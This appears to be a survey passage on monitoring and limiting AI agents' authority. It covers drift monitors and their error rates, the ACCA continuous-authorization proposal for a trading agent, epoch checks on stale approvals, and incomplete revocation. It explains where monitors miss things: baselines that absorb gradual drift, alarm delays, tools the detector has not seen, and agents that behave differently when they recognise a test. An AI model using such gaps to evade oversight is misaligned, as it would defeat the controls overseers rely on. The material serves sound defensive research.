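He, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, tested a monitor meant to detect when an agent departs from its task. They took 80 tasks from three existing collections, which covered desktop software, questions about company filings and queries to a patient database. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 248 runs, averaging 7.9 steps, which the researchers replayed to the monitor one step at a time. Eighty runs were clean, and 81 started clean but left the task at a marked step. In the other 87, the agent appeared to be working on the task but left required work undone, relied on weak evidence or carried on after it had finished.

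Before each run, a language model lists what would count as completing the task. At every step it then fills in a form with fixed choices, such as whether the step clearly broadens the task, slightly broadens it or doesn't broaden it at all. Ordinary code converts the answers into three scores between 0 and 1. They measure how far the agent has left its role (*r*), its goal (*g*) and the available evidence (*e*). The score for step *t* is

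*u*<sub>t</sub> = 0.34*r* + 0.33*g* + 0.33*e* + 0.25φ,

where φ is above zero only if *r*, *g* and *e* all exceed 0.4. The monitor also keeps a running total that gradually forgets old steps:

*s*<sub>t</sub> = 0.85*s*<sub>t−1</sub> + *u*<sub>t</sub>.

It raises an alarm if *u* passes 0.75 or *s* passes 0.65, and in a few other cases. In one run, the agent finished adjusting a volume slider at step 4 and then kept confirming the result. Step 5 scored 0.47 and step 6 scored 0.38. Neither score was high enough alone to trigger the alarm, but the running total was, at 0.85 × 0.47 + 0.38 ≈ 0.78.

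With the small model Qwen3.5-9B filling in the forms, the monitor caught 78 of the 81 departures (96%) and flagged two of the 80 clean runs (2.5%). With GPT-4o it also caught 78, and flagged no clean runs. The average delay with Qwen ranged from zero steps on the patient database to 0.83 on desktop tasks. Three of the 78 alarms came before the departure began, so they were false alarms in runs that later contained a departure. Fixed rules against deleting files, sending data out and opening system files caught no departures, though they were not written for this purpose.

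Even with an average delay of zero, the monitor raises an alarm only after an action has happened, because it checks each action together with its result. That is early enough to stop an agent from reading a second irrelevant file, but too late if the first departure is a payment.

The monitor did much worse on the 87 runs with unfinished, unsupported or surplus work, catching 27 with Qwen and 32 with GPT-4o. With GPT-4o, it caught 30 of the 31 on desktop tasks, where the screen usually shows when the job is done, but only two of the other 56. An extra look at a company filing, or a purchasing agent's request for a quote from a third supplier, may be a waste of time or good practice, and the record looks the same either way. MAS-Shield, which He and colleagues adapted for comparison, caught many more of these runs but also flagged 96.6% of clean runs.

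The researchers constructed the departures, and most real ones are probably less sharp. The clean runs were reference executions of each task, so the false-alarm rate could be higher for an agent with a good reason to change its plan halfway. Run length may matter too. *Technical Report* (2025), an evaluation of goal drift, found that every agent it tested tended to drift further from its instructions in long tasks that required it to adapt, and under adversarial pressure. He and colleagues saw no clear decline in their longer runs, but they counted any run of more than ten steps as long.

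### Comparing an agent with its own past

The designer of a monitor that uses past behaviour has to choose which past behaviour to use. Fernandez compared two choices in a simulation with six tools. For the first 50 steps, the simulated agent used safe tools 75% of the time, more sensitive ones 20% and risky ones 5%. Over the next 250 steps, its use of safe tools fell gradually to 15% and its use of sensitive ones rose to 75%, without breaking a rule. One monitor compared the agent's behaviour with a fixed record of the first 50 steps, and the other compared it with the agent's accumulating history.

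The score based on the accumulating history rose to 0.388 and then fell to 0.270, because the drifted behaviour had become part of the baseline. A frozen record avoids this problem, but if the company permanently moves its business to supplier two, it will keep triggering alarms until someone approves a new baseline.

The frozen monitor was also slow. It raised an alarm 206 steps after this change began. In another run, where the agent delegated work through ever longer chains, the alarm came 80 steps after the change began. In 1,000-step simulations, the delays ranged from 286 to 752 steps. A purchasing agent would have bought the sensors long before then. The score rose only from about 0.15 in normal operation to 0.22 at the end, and the alarm was set at 0.20, so ordinary variation might set it off. None of these runs used a real language model, so although they show how the choice of baseline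 matters, they give little idea of how often the method would work in practice.

In *TraceAegis*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) tested a monitor of this kind on a corporate procurement agent. The monitor learns from past runs which tools normally follow which, and checks whether the sequence makes sense. For example, a medical agent fails the second check if it sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, even if it has called those tools in that order before. The procurement data had 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones. The monitor's F1 score, which combines the share of abnormal runs caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.96.

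Such results may not hold when the agent's tools change. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, trained several detectors on one collection of agent runs and tested them on AgentDojo. None separated hijacked runs from clean ones better than chance. In other tests, the detectors that did best on tools in their training data did worst when more than about half of the calls went to new tools. An agent that changes its plan for a good reason often calls a new tool, so the detector is least reliable when the manager most needs to know whether the change is legitimate.

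Changing the model causes similar problems. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested alarms tuned on dialogues with GPT-4o-mini. Without further tuning, one alarm caught six of 18 drifting dialogues with Llama-3 70B and one of 18 with Gemma 3 12B, allowing 33 turns for each. Another caught 11 with Llama and 16 with Gemma, but it also went off in six and three of the 12 stable dialogues, respectively. These were conversations, not agents with tools, but a company that replaces its agent's model should at least retest its alarms.

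### Predicting a broken limit

An alarm can also come before the harmful action. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, estimate how likely an agent is to break a limit in its next few steps. They track the most sensitive data the agent has seen, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Fixed rules convert these into one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated". From 285 recorded runs, they estimated a table P of the probabilities of moving from one level to another in one step. The chance that an agent at level *i* will have broken a limit within *h* steps is the entry for *i* and "violated" in

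P<sup>h</sup>,

which is P multiplied by itself until it appears *h* times. The monitor uses a separate table for each type of task, and raises an alarm if the probability is too high.

Claude Sonnet produced the runs in a simulated environment. On 72 runs held back for testing, the monitor caught 94.7% of the 38 that broke a limit and wrongly flagged 11.8% of the 34 that didn't. Warnings came an average of 3.7 steps ahead. A language model that judged each step without seeing earlier ones caught 52.6% and wrongly flagged 38.2%.

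These figures make the monitor look better than it is, because the violations were concentrated in certain tasks. All 100 research and communication runs broke a limit, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but only six of the 157 system administration and debugging runs did. A rule that ignored the agent's behaviour and flagged every run in the first two groups and no others would do about as well as the monitor, catching 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and wrongly flagging 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%).

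The monitor also can't inspect the content of what the agent sends, so if an agent reads customer records and then emails a properly anonymised summary, the monitor treats this like an email of the raw data. A purchasing agent that read the stock records and then wrote to a new carrier could trigger it in the same way.

| Experiment | Test data | Caught | False alarms | Timing of the alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
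| He and colleagues, leaving the task | 81 drifting and 80 clean runs | 96% | 2.5% | 0 to 0.83 steps after the drift began, on average |
| He and colleagues, unfinished or surplus work | 87 runs, with the same 80 clean ones | 31% | 2.5% | – |
| Dhodapkar and Pishori | 38 runs that broke a limit and 34 that didn't | 94.7% | 11.8% | 3.7 steps before the violation, on average |
| Fernandez, gradual changes in a simulation | Three runs of 300 steps | All three | – | 80 to 208 steps after the drift began |

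The two rows for He and colleagues use the Qwen results.

### Why most alarms can be wrong

About half the runs in these tests contained something the monitor should flag. In ordinary work the proportion is likely to be far smaller, so a larger share of alarms would be false. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are out of bounds. A monitor that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the other 990 would raise nine correct alarms and about 20 false ones.

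In general, let π be the share of actions that are out of bounds, *d* the share of those that the monitor catches and *f* the share of acceptable actions that it wrongly flags. The probability that an alarm is right is

π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*) = 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0198) ≈ 31%.

Catching every bad action would raise the share of alarms that are real violations to only about 34%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% instead would raise it to 82%. When bad actions are rare, reducing false alarms gives the manager far more reason to trust an alarm than catching the last few violations does.

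False alarms also accumulate over a task. If each action has an independent 2% chance of triggering one, a clean task of 100 actions has about an 87% chance of at least one (1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>). Even at the 0.4% rate that Anthropic measured for Claude Code's classifier on ordinary calls, the chance would be about 33%. Real errors probably cluster, because whatever confuses the monitor at one step is often still there at the next. More tasks would then finish without an alarm, but the others would have several, and at the 2% rate the average would still be two per 100 actions.

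Abbasi and colleagues measured this effect with trained detectors. In the 11 published evaluations they reviewed, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share. One of their own detectors scored 0.879 on a standard measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but if 2% of runs were attacks, only 7.6% of its alarms would be right. At the same 2%, published rates imply that 44% of alarms would be right for the monitor from He and colleagues and 14% for the one from Dhodapkar and Pishori. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) mentions a much worse detector, which wrongly flagged 66.7% of benign data.

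### Choosing a response by its cost

If seven alarms in ten are wrong, a system that revokes all the agent's authority at every alarm will mostly interrupt honest work. It can do something smaller, such as hold new orders for ten minutes while the agent goes on reading catalogues. Let *p* be the probability that the alarm is right, H the harm that a response prevents if it is, and C the cost of the response if it isn't. The response is worth making when

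*p*H > (1 − *p*)C, or equivalently *p* > C / (C + H).

Suppose a short hold costs the company $10 in lost time and full revocation costs $150, because the agent has to start again. The alarm may be about a stock reservation that the company can cancel for $50, or a $4,400 payment that it can't get back. Assume for now that either response would prevent the harm.

| Action in doubt | Response | Cost if the alarm is wrong | Harm prevented if it is right | How likely the alarm must be to be right |
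| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reservation | Short hold | $10 | $50 | 17% |
| Reservation | Full revocation | $150 | $50 | 75% |
| Payment | Short hold | $10 | $4,400 | 0.2% |
| Payment | Full revocation | $150 | $4,400 | 3.3% |

If alarms are right 31% of the time, the company should respond to one by holding the reservation, but shouldn't revoke everything. For the payment, holding or revoking is better than doing nothing, and holding is still cheaper as long as it works.

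The conclusion reverses when an action is irreversible and the hold might fail to stop it, for instance because the hold covers one payment service and the agent has access to another. Revocation costs $140 more than the hold when the alarm is wrong, which averages about $96 per alarm. If the hold has a probability *q* of letting the payment through, the extra expected loss is 0.31 × *q* × $4,400, which exceeds $96 once *q* is above about 7%. For the $50 reservation, even a hold that never worked would lose only about $16 per alarm, so revocation would never be worth the extra cost. The figures are invented, but the comparison doesn't depend much on them. A weak alarm can justify a drastic response if the possible loss is large, permanent and hard to block with a narrower one.

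Revocation can also do permanent damage. If it loses the company supplier two's $4,400 offer and the only alternative is the first supplier at $5,200, a false alarm costs $800. A hold can also lose the offer if the manager takes too long to review it. The company therefore has to estimate these costs for each kind of action before any alarm sounds, including the cost of stopping halfway.

No response to detected drift can undo a payment that has already gone through. The enforcement point therefore has to check irreversible actions before they happen, and a company might reasonably require fresh approval for each one, whether or not a monitor has flagged anything. Later alarms are still useful for limiting what the agent does next.

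Several designs allow a range of responses. The monitor from He and colleagues can allow a step, ask for a justification, direct the agent back to its task or contain it. They advise treating the monitor's labels as support for a decision, not as proof of bad intent. Dhodapkar and Pishori suggest blocking the action, adding a warning to what the agent reads, pausing for human input or proposing a safer alternative. OpenAI reports in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that in 2026 it paused its internal deployment of a model built for long tasks after unwanted behaviour, and later restored limited access with monitoring.

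The identity company Daon (2026) has patented a design that connects such checks to permissions. The US patent, issued on 21 July 2026, describes a checkpoint that checks whether the agent is still linked to the right person and behaving as expected, and what it is asking to do. If the request passes, the system issues a short-lived permission for that kind of action. At higher risk, it can restrict the agent's access, shorten the permission or limit how often the agent may act. Daon gives the example of a company that lets an agent prepare transactions but asks the responsible person to approve irreversible ones. An earlier Daon patent covers monitoring an agent's behaviour and reducing its permissions in response. Biometric Update's *Daon expands AI agent governance patent portfolio* notes that the patented capabilities are not on sale, and a patent provides no evidence of how often the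 checks would be right.

Sending the manager all 29 alarms, 20 of them false, would probably bring back consent fatigue. Automatically reducing the agent's authority by a small amount avoids some of this if the system can restore that authority when later evidence clears the agent. But an alarm alone doesn't determine how much the agent should still be allowed to spend, and when an agent's risks change from minute to minute, someone has to turn the alarm into a new limit.

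## Cutting a trading agent's limits when conditions change: the ACCA proposal

Mehdi Shajari's November 2026 preprint, *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes recalculating an agent's limits whenever the reasons for them change. He presents the approach, ACCA, as an extension of UCON, the usage-control model that keeps checking access after granting it. A monitor's alarm, a new model, a stale data feed or a sudden change in the market can trigger a recalculation. Most of these events affect the limits indirectly, through the evidence that the agent can be trusted with its present authority. A written policy then determines how much authority the remaining evidence justifies.

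The ACCA proposal uses the example of an agent that manages a share portfolio and places orders through a broker. The principal, meaning the person or organisation the agent trades for, declares a ceiling that includes a limit of $30,000 per order. The agent's active authority is smaller. In normal conditions it may place live orders of up to $10,000 without asking anyone. Trading illustrates the problem well because the market can change within minutes while the agent's model, instructions and tools stay the same.

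### When a valid test result stops applying

Evidence in ACCA can be a test result, a security check or a record of the agent's behaviour. It is valid if it is genuine and hasn't expired. It is applicable if present conditions meet the assumptions under which somebody obtained it. Let X<sub>t</sub> be the state of the agent and its surroundings at time *t*. A piece of evidence *e* counts only if

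valid(*e*, *t*) and applicable(*e*, X<sub>t</sub>)

are both true.

Shajari illustrates this with a test result labelled E-17, which supports the claims that the agent's model and trading strategy are sound. E-17 applies only while the agent uses model M1, the market is "normal" or "elevated", and the market data is no more than 30 seconds old. If the market becomes far more volatile, E-17 is still an accurate record of the test. But nobody has tested the agent in such a market, so the result no longer justifies letting the agent trade alone. The system can reach that conclusion without deciding that the agent has become unsafe.

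The distinction matters for trading agents because their results often don't carry over to other markets or conditions. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) tested language models on stock and prediction markets and found that performance in one did not generalise to the other. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025) found that language-model strategies were too cautious in years when the market rose by at least 20% and too aggressive in years when it fell by at least 20%. A good record from a calm or rising market could therefore be misleading when a large order is most dangerous.

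An agent can also make earlier evidence about itself inapplicable by learning. In another of Shajari's examples, an agent practises with simulated money and uses the experience to revise its memory and its method of placing orders. The revised agent may be better at its job, but it doesn't automatically inherit the authority supported by the earlier test, which examined the old method.

Safety engineers already use a similar idea in assurance cases, which are structured arguments that connect evidence to claims about a system's safety. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes monitors that detect when a running system violates a design assumption, so that engineers can weaken or reopen the claims that depended on it. ACCA also reduces the agent's permissions when those claims weaken.

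### From a market disruption to a smaller limit

Suppose prices start to swing violently and buyers become scarce. The change passes through the system as follows:

1. A market monitor reports that volatility is too high and liquidity too low for the conditions E-17 assumes.
2. The system consults a dependency graph, a map of which evidence rests on which assumptions and which claims rest on which evidence. It finds that E-17 depends on the state of the market.
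3. It checks E-17 again. The result is still valid but no longer applies.
4. The claims about the model and the strategy lose their support, assuming no other evidence backs them. A combined claim called "safe autonomous trading" requires both, along with seven others about matters such as data quality and the health of the broker's service, so it loses support too.
5. The principal's policy contains a response for that case. It lowers the limit from $10,000 to $1,000 per order, withdraws permission to trade in the live market and lets the agent only propose orders, which need a person's approval.

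In general, let B be the ceiling, E the evidence that is both valid and applicable, C the claims it supports and P the policy. The agent's active authority is

A = F(B, X, E, C, P), where A may never be broader than B.

Whoever writes the policy has to choose the $1,000 figure, because the evidence doesn't determine it, and two principals can reasonably choose differently. In one of Shajari's tests, after the same loss of support, one agent could only propose orders of up to $1,000, while another with a more tolerant policy could still place live orders of up to $5,000 on its own. ACCA is therefore better for deciding when a limit should change than how far it should fall.

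A much simpler rule, "if volatility passes this threshold, cap orders at $1,000", would have produced the same cut. The extra steps are useful mainly when the evidence changes. If the company later tests the agent in volatile markets and it does well, the new result can support the two claims during the next disruption, and the limits can stay where they are without anyone finding and editing the old rule. One result may also support many permissions, which would otherwise each need a rule. But somebody has to write down E-17's assumptions in either case, and Shajari accepts that he hasn't shown his method to be less work than a careful list of rules. He also uses a plain rule to stop the agent from placing orders when the exchange halts trading, because evidence is irrelevant there.

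### Smaller limits, human approval or advice only

ACCA treats authority as a set of separate limits, so it can cut an agent's authority in different ways. The limits cover the actions the agent may take, the accounts and instruments it may use, the size of each order and of its total position, its freedom to act alone, its right to delegate, the approvals it needs, and whether it trades in a simulation, with pretend money ("paper" trading) or in the live market. These limits are separate from how much money the account has or can borrow. If the principal has prohibited borrowing, the agent may not borrow even if a broker offers the account a large loan.

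Shajari defines five levels of autonomy for trading.

| Level | What the agent may do |
| --- | --- |
| A0 | Observe the market |
| A1 | Analyse, recommend and propose orders, but not carry them out |
| A2 | Carry out an order after a person or another outside party has confirmed it |
| A3 | Carry out orders alone, within its limits |
| A4 | Carry out orders and delegate limited authority to other agents |

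In the market disruption, the agent falls from A3 to A1. It can still read the news and suggest trades, which may be useful in a crisis, but a person or a separate process has to release any order. A milder policy might leave it at A3 with a smaller limit, or move it to A2.

The sample profile in the preprint has different responses for different problems.

| Problem | Response |
| --- | --- |
| "Safe autonomous trading" has lost its support | Level A1, proposals of up to $1,000, human approval |
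| The quality of the market data has fallen | No live trading, but paper trading may continue |
| Text from an untrusted source may be influencing the agent | No live trading, level A1, human approval |
| The exchange has halted trading | No orders |

A drift alarm would come in at the third response. ACCA doesn't detect drift, so an alarm is only as reliable as the monitor that raises it. Shajari recommends recording an isolated weak anomaly and waiting until it persists or a second source confirms it before the system cuts anything. A severe and credible signal could justify an immediate cut. This advice matches the cost comparison for false alarms, although he gives no method for calculating the thresholds.

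The responses can overlap. If the data feed falls 40 seconds behind, the second response seems to fit, but E-17 also stops applying after 30 seconds. Unless other evidence supports the same claims, "safe autonomous trading" is then no longer supported, so the first, harsher response also takes effect and the agent loses as much authority as it would in a market crash. The profile is only an illustration, but whoever writes a real one would have to work through such combinations.

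Cutting an agent's limits can also do harm. An agent that loses all permission to trade live in a falling market can't sell the shares it holds. Shajari's list of trading actions separates reducing and closing a position from placing an order, so a policy could still allow those two actions, but his sample responses don't make this exception. And if several agents drop to A1 together, the people in charge receive all their proposals at the busiest moment of the day, when consent fatigue is probably worst.

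### Getting authority back

When the market returns to normal, E-17 applies again and supports the claims, so the agent gets back its $10,000 limit and can trade alone again. Nobody has to repeat the test, because the result was valid throughout.

The agent's authority can't grow past the $30,000 ceiling, however good the evidence that it trades reliably, because that evidence doesn't show how much money the principal is willing to risk. Only the principal, or somebody authorized to act for it, can raise the ceiling. Shajari makes this a requirement for the component that calculates A and credits Zhang and Zhang with the closest earlier design.

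If the company replaces M1 with another model and then switches back, Zhang and Zhang's grant stays suspended. Under ACCA, E-17 would apply again as soon as M1 returned, provided E-17's other assumptions held. ACCA's approach is more convenient, but it is riskier if the other model left something harmful in the agent's memory and nobody had listed the memory among E-17's assumptions.

Restoring authority automatically can also make it fluctuate rapidly. If the age of the market data moves from 29 seconds to 31 and back, the agent loses most of its authority and regains it a moment later, perhaps many times an hour. Shajari suggests adding a cool-down period before authority returns and making cuts take effect faster than increases. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) uses a similar asymmetry for a vehicle function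 that detects construction cones. Confidence in a safety claim rises while no violations occur and falls promptly when one does.

An attacker could cause the flicker deliberately, for example by delaying the data feed. Shajari calls this an authority-denial attack. The attacker gains no permission but stops the agent from working. A cool-down makes the interruptions less frequent but longer. He proposes asking for confirmation of ambiguous signals while acting immediately on a proven security failure. He has not tested how well this resists an attacker.

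ACCA also allows an agent to earn authority it has never held, as long as that authority stays below the ceiling. Any change that permits even one request the old limits refused has to meet the policy's conditions for promotion. The agent may ask for more authority, but someone else has to collect or confirm the evidence and judge it. An agent that has done well at paper trading, which uses pretend money, might qualify to buy small amounts of a few widely traded shares, while borrowing and derivatives remain off limits. Paper trading can't show what happens when a real order moves the price or when the broker fills only part of it, so the first live orders should be small and closely watched. Shajari tested recovery after a cut, but not this gradual promotion.

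### An order approved under epoch 41

A lower limit is of little use if orders approved under the old one can still go through. ACCA therefore gives each version of the agent's active authority a number, called an epoch. The number rises by one whenever the active authority changes, in either direction, and otherwise stays the same. Every approval carries the epoch in which the system issued it, and the enforcement point refuses a request *q* if

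epoch(*q*) ≠ current epoch.

Suppose the current epoch is 41 and the agent asks to buy $8,000 of shares. The limit is $10,000, so the system approves the order and queues it. While the order waits, the market disruption cuts the limit to $1,000 and raises the epoch to 42. The approval was correct when the system issued it, but the enforcement point compares the approval's epoch, 41, with the current epoch, 42, and refuses the order. The agent may apply again, but the system now judges the request under the limits of epoch 42, so an $8,000 live order fails.

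The purchasing agent could run into the same problem. OWASP, a foundation that publishes software security guidance, describes a case in which a procurement agent gets approval for a purchase, the user's spending limit then falls, and the purchase still goes ahead on the old token. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) treats such outdated tokens as a problem of keeping stored copies consistent with the original. Short expiry times reduce how long an old copy stays valid, but an order can go wrong within seconds.

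By design, a change of epoch invalidates every waiting order, even one the new limits would allow. If the market recovers while the $8,000 order is still waiting, the epoch rises to 43 and the limits return to what they were in epoch 41, but the enforcement point still refuses the order. That is probably wise, since the price may have moved too. Refusing an order is harder to defend when the change had nothing to do with it. The agent's whole authority shares one epoch, so losing the right to delegate would also cancel a waiting order for $500 of shares. Shajari mentions separate epochs for different tasks or types of action as a possible extension, which he hasn't built.

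The epoch check also lets some outdated approvals through. Suppose the $8,000 order needed clearance from the compliance department, which gave it and then withdrew it. The agent's general limits haven't changed, so the epoch is still 41 and the order passes the check. To fix this, Shajari proposes a second version number for facts about particular orders, but his prototype doesn't enforce it.

*Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) gives a reason to take that gap seriously. An approval can go out of date because the permission is withdrawn or because the thing it refers to is revised. A dispatcher, the component that starts approved work, passed every cancellation test when it checked only for withdrawn permissions, but it failed every test in which the revision changed in the meantime.

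Even when the enforcement point checks the right numbers, the epoch may rise between that check and the broker's acceptance of the order. Within its own database, a company can prevent this race with an atomic step, as in the budget ledger. An outside broker's system would have to refuse orders with an old epoch. Shajari asks each company to state which guarantee it has for each route, so that a policy can require a stronger guarantee for more serious actions.

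### What the scenario tests covered

Shajari built a prototype on AI Hedge Fund, an open-source trading project, and connected it to a simulated broker. In the six scenarios tested, the test code supplied each change directly, so the prototype didn't have to detect any in a real market.

| Scenario | What happened | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Undeclared actions | The agent requested an options trade and a structured derivative, although its authority covered only selected shares | The system refused both, while an ordinary order for Nvidia shares went through |
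| New model | Another model replaced the one that the evidence covered | The agent's authority shrank, but the preprint doesn't report the new limits |
| Market disruption | The market moved from a tested state to an untested one and back | The limit fell from $10,000 to $1,000 and later recovered, as the epoch rose from 1 to 2 to 3 |
| Two policies | Two principals faced the same change with the same evidence | One agent could only propose orders of up to $1,000, and the other could place live orders of up to $5,000 |
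| Irrelevant change | The dashboard's colour theme changed | The limits and the epoch stayed the same, and an earlier approval still worked |
| Old approval | The agent used an approval from epoch 1 after the epoch had risen to 2 | The system refused it and made no call to the broker |

All 93 automated tests passed. Of these, 48 cover these scenarios and the checks on the trading profile, 25 cover the general machinery, and 20 apply that machinery to invented examples from computer security. Shajari treats the computer security examples as exploratory and doesn't count them as evidence.

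The tests form a regression suite, which programmers rerun after each change to check that the software still behaves as intended. Passing shows that the design is specific enough to implement and that the code follows it in the tested cases. The dashboard test is useful because a system that cancelled every approval at every change would pass the test of old approvals but be almost useless in practice.

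The 93 out of 93 result doesn't measure how often ACCA would cut a real agent's limits at the right time, how many bad trades it would prevent or how many good ones it would block. Shajari wrote the design, the software and the tests, and he chose cases that exercise the features he had built. If he overlooked a danger in the design, he probably overlooked it in the tests too. He states most of these limitations. He also discloses two pending Canadian patent applications on related methods, and the use of ChatGPT and Claude for analysis, formulas and drafting. The code is public, so others can add the cases he missed.

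Even the queue example is only partly tested. The old-approval scenario presented the outdated approval directly to the enforcement point, without queuing an order, changing the market while it waited and then releasing it.

In the computer-security version of the prototype, comparing two epochs took an average of 0.08 microseconds, and recalculating the agent's authority took 3.6. These measurements leave out the network, the database, the broker and the collection of evidence, which would take nearly all the time in practice.

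A more informative experiment would compare ACCA with a well-made alternative, such as short-lived approvals combined with hand-written rules that respond to events. Shajari proposes giving both systems the same observations and counting the outdated orders each lets through, the legitimate work it interrupts and the hours people spend maintaining it. Someone other than the designers should choose some of the changes in conditions, and the designers shouldn't see those in advance.

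### Changes that nobody declared or noticed

Such a comparison would probably test the dependency graph most severely. ACCA reacts to a change only if somebody has already recorded that a piece of evidence or a rule depends on it. The sample profile shows how easily a dependency can be left out. E-17 supports the claim that the trading strategy is sound, but its listed assumptions cover only the market, the model and the age of the data. They omit the strategy itself, as well as the agent's instructions and tools. If the company replaced the strategy and kept everything else, E-17 would still apply, and the system would treat the new strategy as tested.

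This example is abridged, and a real profile would presumably include the strategy's version. But nobody can list everything a test result depends on. Before a crisis, a company may not know that its agent's good results relied on a particular group of other traders being active. Checking that the graph follows its own rules won't reveal dependencies that are missing from it. Shajari calls discovering unknown dependencies an open problem.

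A company could reduce the danger by treating any change it can't classify as a reason to cut authority, but then a change to the dashboard's colour theme would again cancel approvals. A narrower default might apply only to changes in the agent itself, such as a new prompt or tool. Those are fairly easy to list, but the default wouldn't help with changes in the market.

A declared dependency does nothing until a monitor reports the change. Suppose the market falls at 10:00, the monitor registers this at 10:05, and the agent places one $10,000 order a minute. It can place about $50,000 of orders under limits that have already lost their justification. The epoch check approves every one, because the epoch hasn't changed yet. In general, if *n* is the number of orders per minute, *v* the limit per order and *d* the delay in minutes, the agent can place orders worth up to

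*n* × *v* × *d*

before the cut. A limit on total exposure or daily loss, both of which the trading profile includes, puts a bound on the damage that doesn't depend on the monitor's speed. Because the tests inject each change directly, they provide no estimate of *d*.

Evidence can also be valid and applicable but still wrong about how the agent will behave. An agent that can tell a test from real trading may act differently in each, so a good test result in similar market conditions may overstate how carefully it will trade with real money. Shajari suggests adding a third requirement, that the evidence be representative of real use, but hasn't worked out how to check this.

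All the results he counts come from trading, which is in some ways an easy domain because computers already record volatility, liquidity and order size every second. A purchasing agent's test might assume that suppliers describe their products honestly, and no data feed shows when they stop. The method may carry over to other fields, but each would need its own list of actions, evidence and assumptions, and experts to check that the list makes sense.

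Even with a complete graph and an instant monitor, the new limit would not stop every order. The enforcement point can refuse the $8,000 order while it is still in the company's queue, but the new limit can't recall it if the broker accepted it even a second before the epoch changed. Work that has already passed to other providers needs separate controls like those *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) proposes.

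## Making a revocation take effect everywhere: root-scoped quiescence

Suppose the manager cancels the sensor purchase on Wednesday afternoon. The purchasing agent's process ends within a second, but it has been working since Monday and has left unfinished business with other companies. Supplier two is holding 200 sensors on a reservation. A message asking the shipping agent to pay a carrier is waiting in that agent's queue. The shipping agent has a token derived from the purchasing agent's, and a job on the company's scheduler will reorder any missing sensors on Friday. Each of these can still lead to a payment or a delivery.

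In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, a September 2026 preprint, Zhu and Wang call such leftovers carriers because they carry the agent's authority onward. A revocation works only if it deals with every carrier, but each of the usual ways of stopping an agent deals with only some of them.

### What each way of stopping leaves running

| Measure | What it establishes | What can still happen |
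| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancelling an MCP or A2A task | The service accepted the request to stop, or tried to stop | Work already under way may finish, along with any sub-tasks it started |
| Ending the process | One program has stopped | Queued messages, scheduled jobs and other agents carry on |
| Revoking an OAuth token | The authorization server no longer accepts that token | Derived tokens may still work, and some services may not notice the change |
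| Letting a short-lived token expire | Nobody can use the token for new calls after a known time | Work that a service accepted earlier continues |
| Sending a Shared Signals event | Other services receive notice that access has ended | A service may act late or not at all |

A2A (Agent2Agent) is a protocol through which agents hand tasks to one another, and MCP has an extension for long-running tasks. In both, cancellation is cooperative. According to Zhu and Wang, a cancelled MCP task may take a while to reach its final state, and A2A guarantees only an attempt to cancel. This is sensible because the remote service may already have done something irreversible when the request arrives, so it couldn't guarantee an instant stop. A successful reply to a cancellation request is therefore weak evidence that the work has stopped.

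The same thing happens inside ordinary agent software. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used frameworks and found that a tool call could still take effect in all of them after the run appeared cancelled to the calling program. In three, it could also take effect after a reported timeout.

OAuth's standard revocation request names one token. If the company revokes the purchasing agent's token, the shipping agent's may still work, depending on how the issuer links the two. A service that verifies tokens itself, without contacting the authorization server, may also keep accepting the revoked one. With macaroons, the issuer doesn't know which narrower copies exist. It can reject the identifier that all the copies share, but that cuts off everyone who holds a copy.

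Short lifetimes at least limit the delay. Suppose news of a revocation takes δ seconds to reach the issuer, which then stops renewing tokens that last L seconds each. An agent that renewed its token just before the news arrived can continue for up to L + δ seconds. If it makes *v* calls per second, it can make at most

*v* × (L + δ)

calls in that time. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, suggest this product as a budget for outdated authority, but they don't measure δ. With the 300-second tokens from McGuinness's invoice example, a one-minute delay and one order a minute, the agent could place six more orders.

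Expiry needs nobody to act, so it still works when the manager is on a flight or the company has lost contact with the agent. However, it affects only calls that present the token. If a carrier's system accepted a payment instruction on Tuesday, it may never check the token again. Bucci regards finite lifetimes as a practical way to limit how long authority can outlast its justification, but argues that authority should still end as soon as the justification does, whatever the expiry date.

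The Shared Signals Framework, a standard from the OpenID Foundation, deals with the delay more directly by letting one service send signed notices of security events to others. Its Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines events such as the end of a user's session. When the manager revokes access, the company's login system could notify a procurement platform at once, minutes before the token expires. The sender can push each event, or the receiver can collect events at intervals. A platform that collects them once a minute may learn of the revocation up to a minute late. An acknowledgement confirms that the notice arrived, but the receiver's own policy determines what happens next. A platform that ends the agent's session may still process an order it accepted earlier.

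Some delay is unavoidable. Bucci points out that a revocation and a request can be sent from different places at about the same time, and either may arrive first. A service may also be unable to check whether the authority is still current. Most systems then proceed with the request, but Bucci recommends that they refuse by default, with deliberate exceptions for cases such as emergency access.

### Old requests that outlive a revocation

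Even after every server has applied a revocation, requests that those servers approved earlier may still take effect. Santos-Grueiro (2026) demonstrated this with real software in *When Does Authorization End?* by pausing a request just after the software approved it, changing the permissions, waiting until the change appeared complete, and then releasing the request.

In Kafka, which passes records between programs, a client's earlier request still added its record after every server had applied the removal of that client's permission to write. This happened in all 10 trials. In Kubernetes, which manages programs across many machines, an earlier request to create a configuration object also succeeded in all 30 trials. NATS, another messaging system, can report that it has no messages stored or waiting while a program is still working on one it has already received. That program went on to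 publish its result in all 30 trials.

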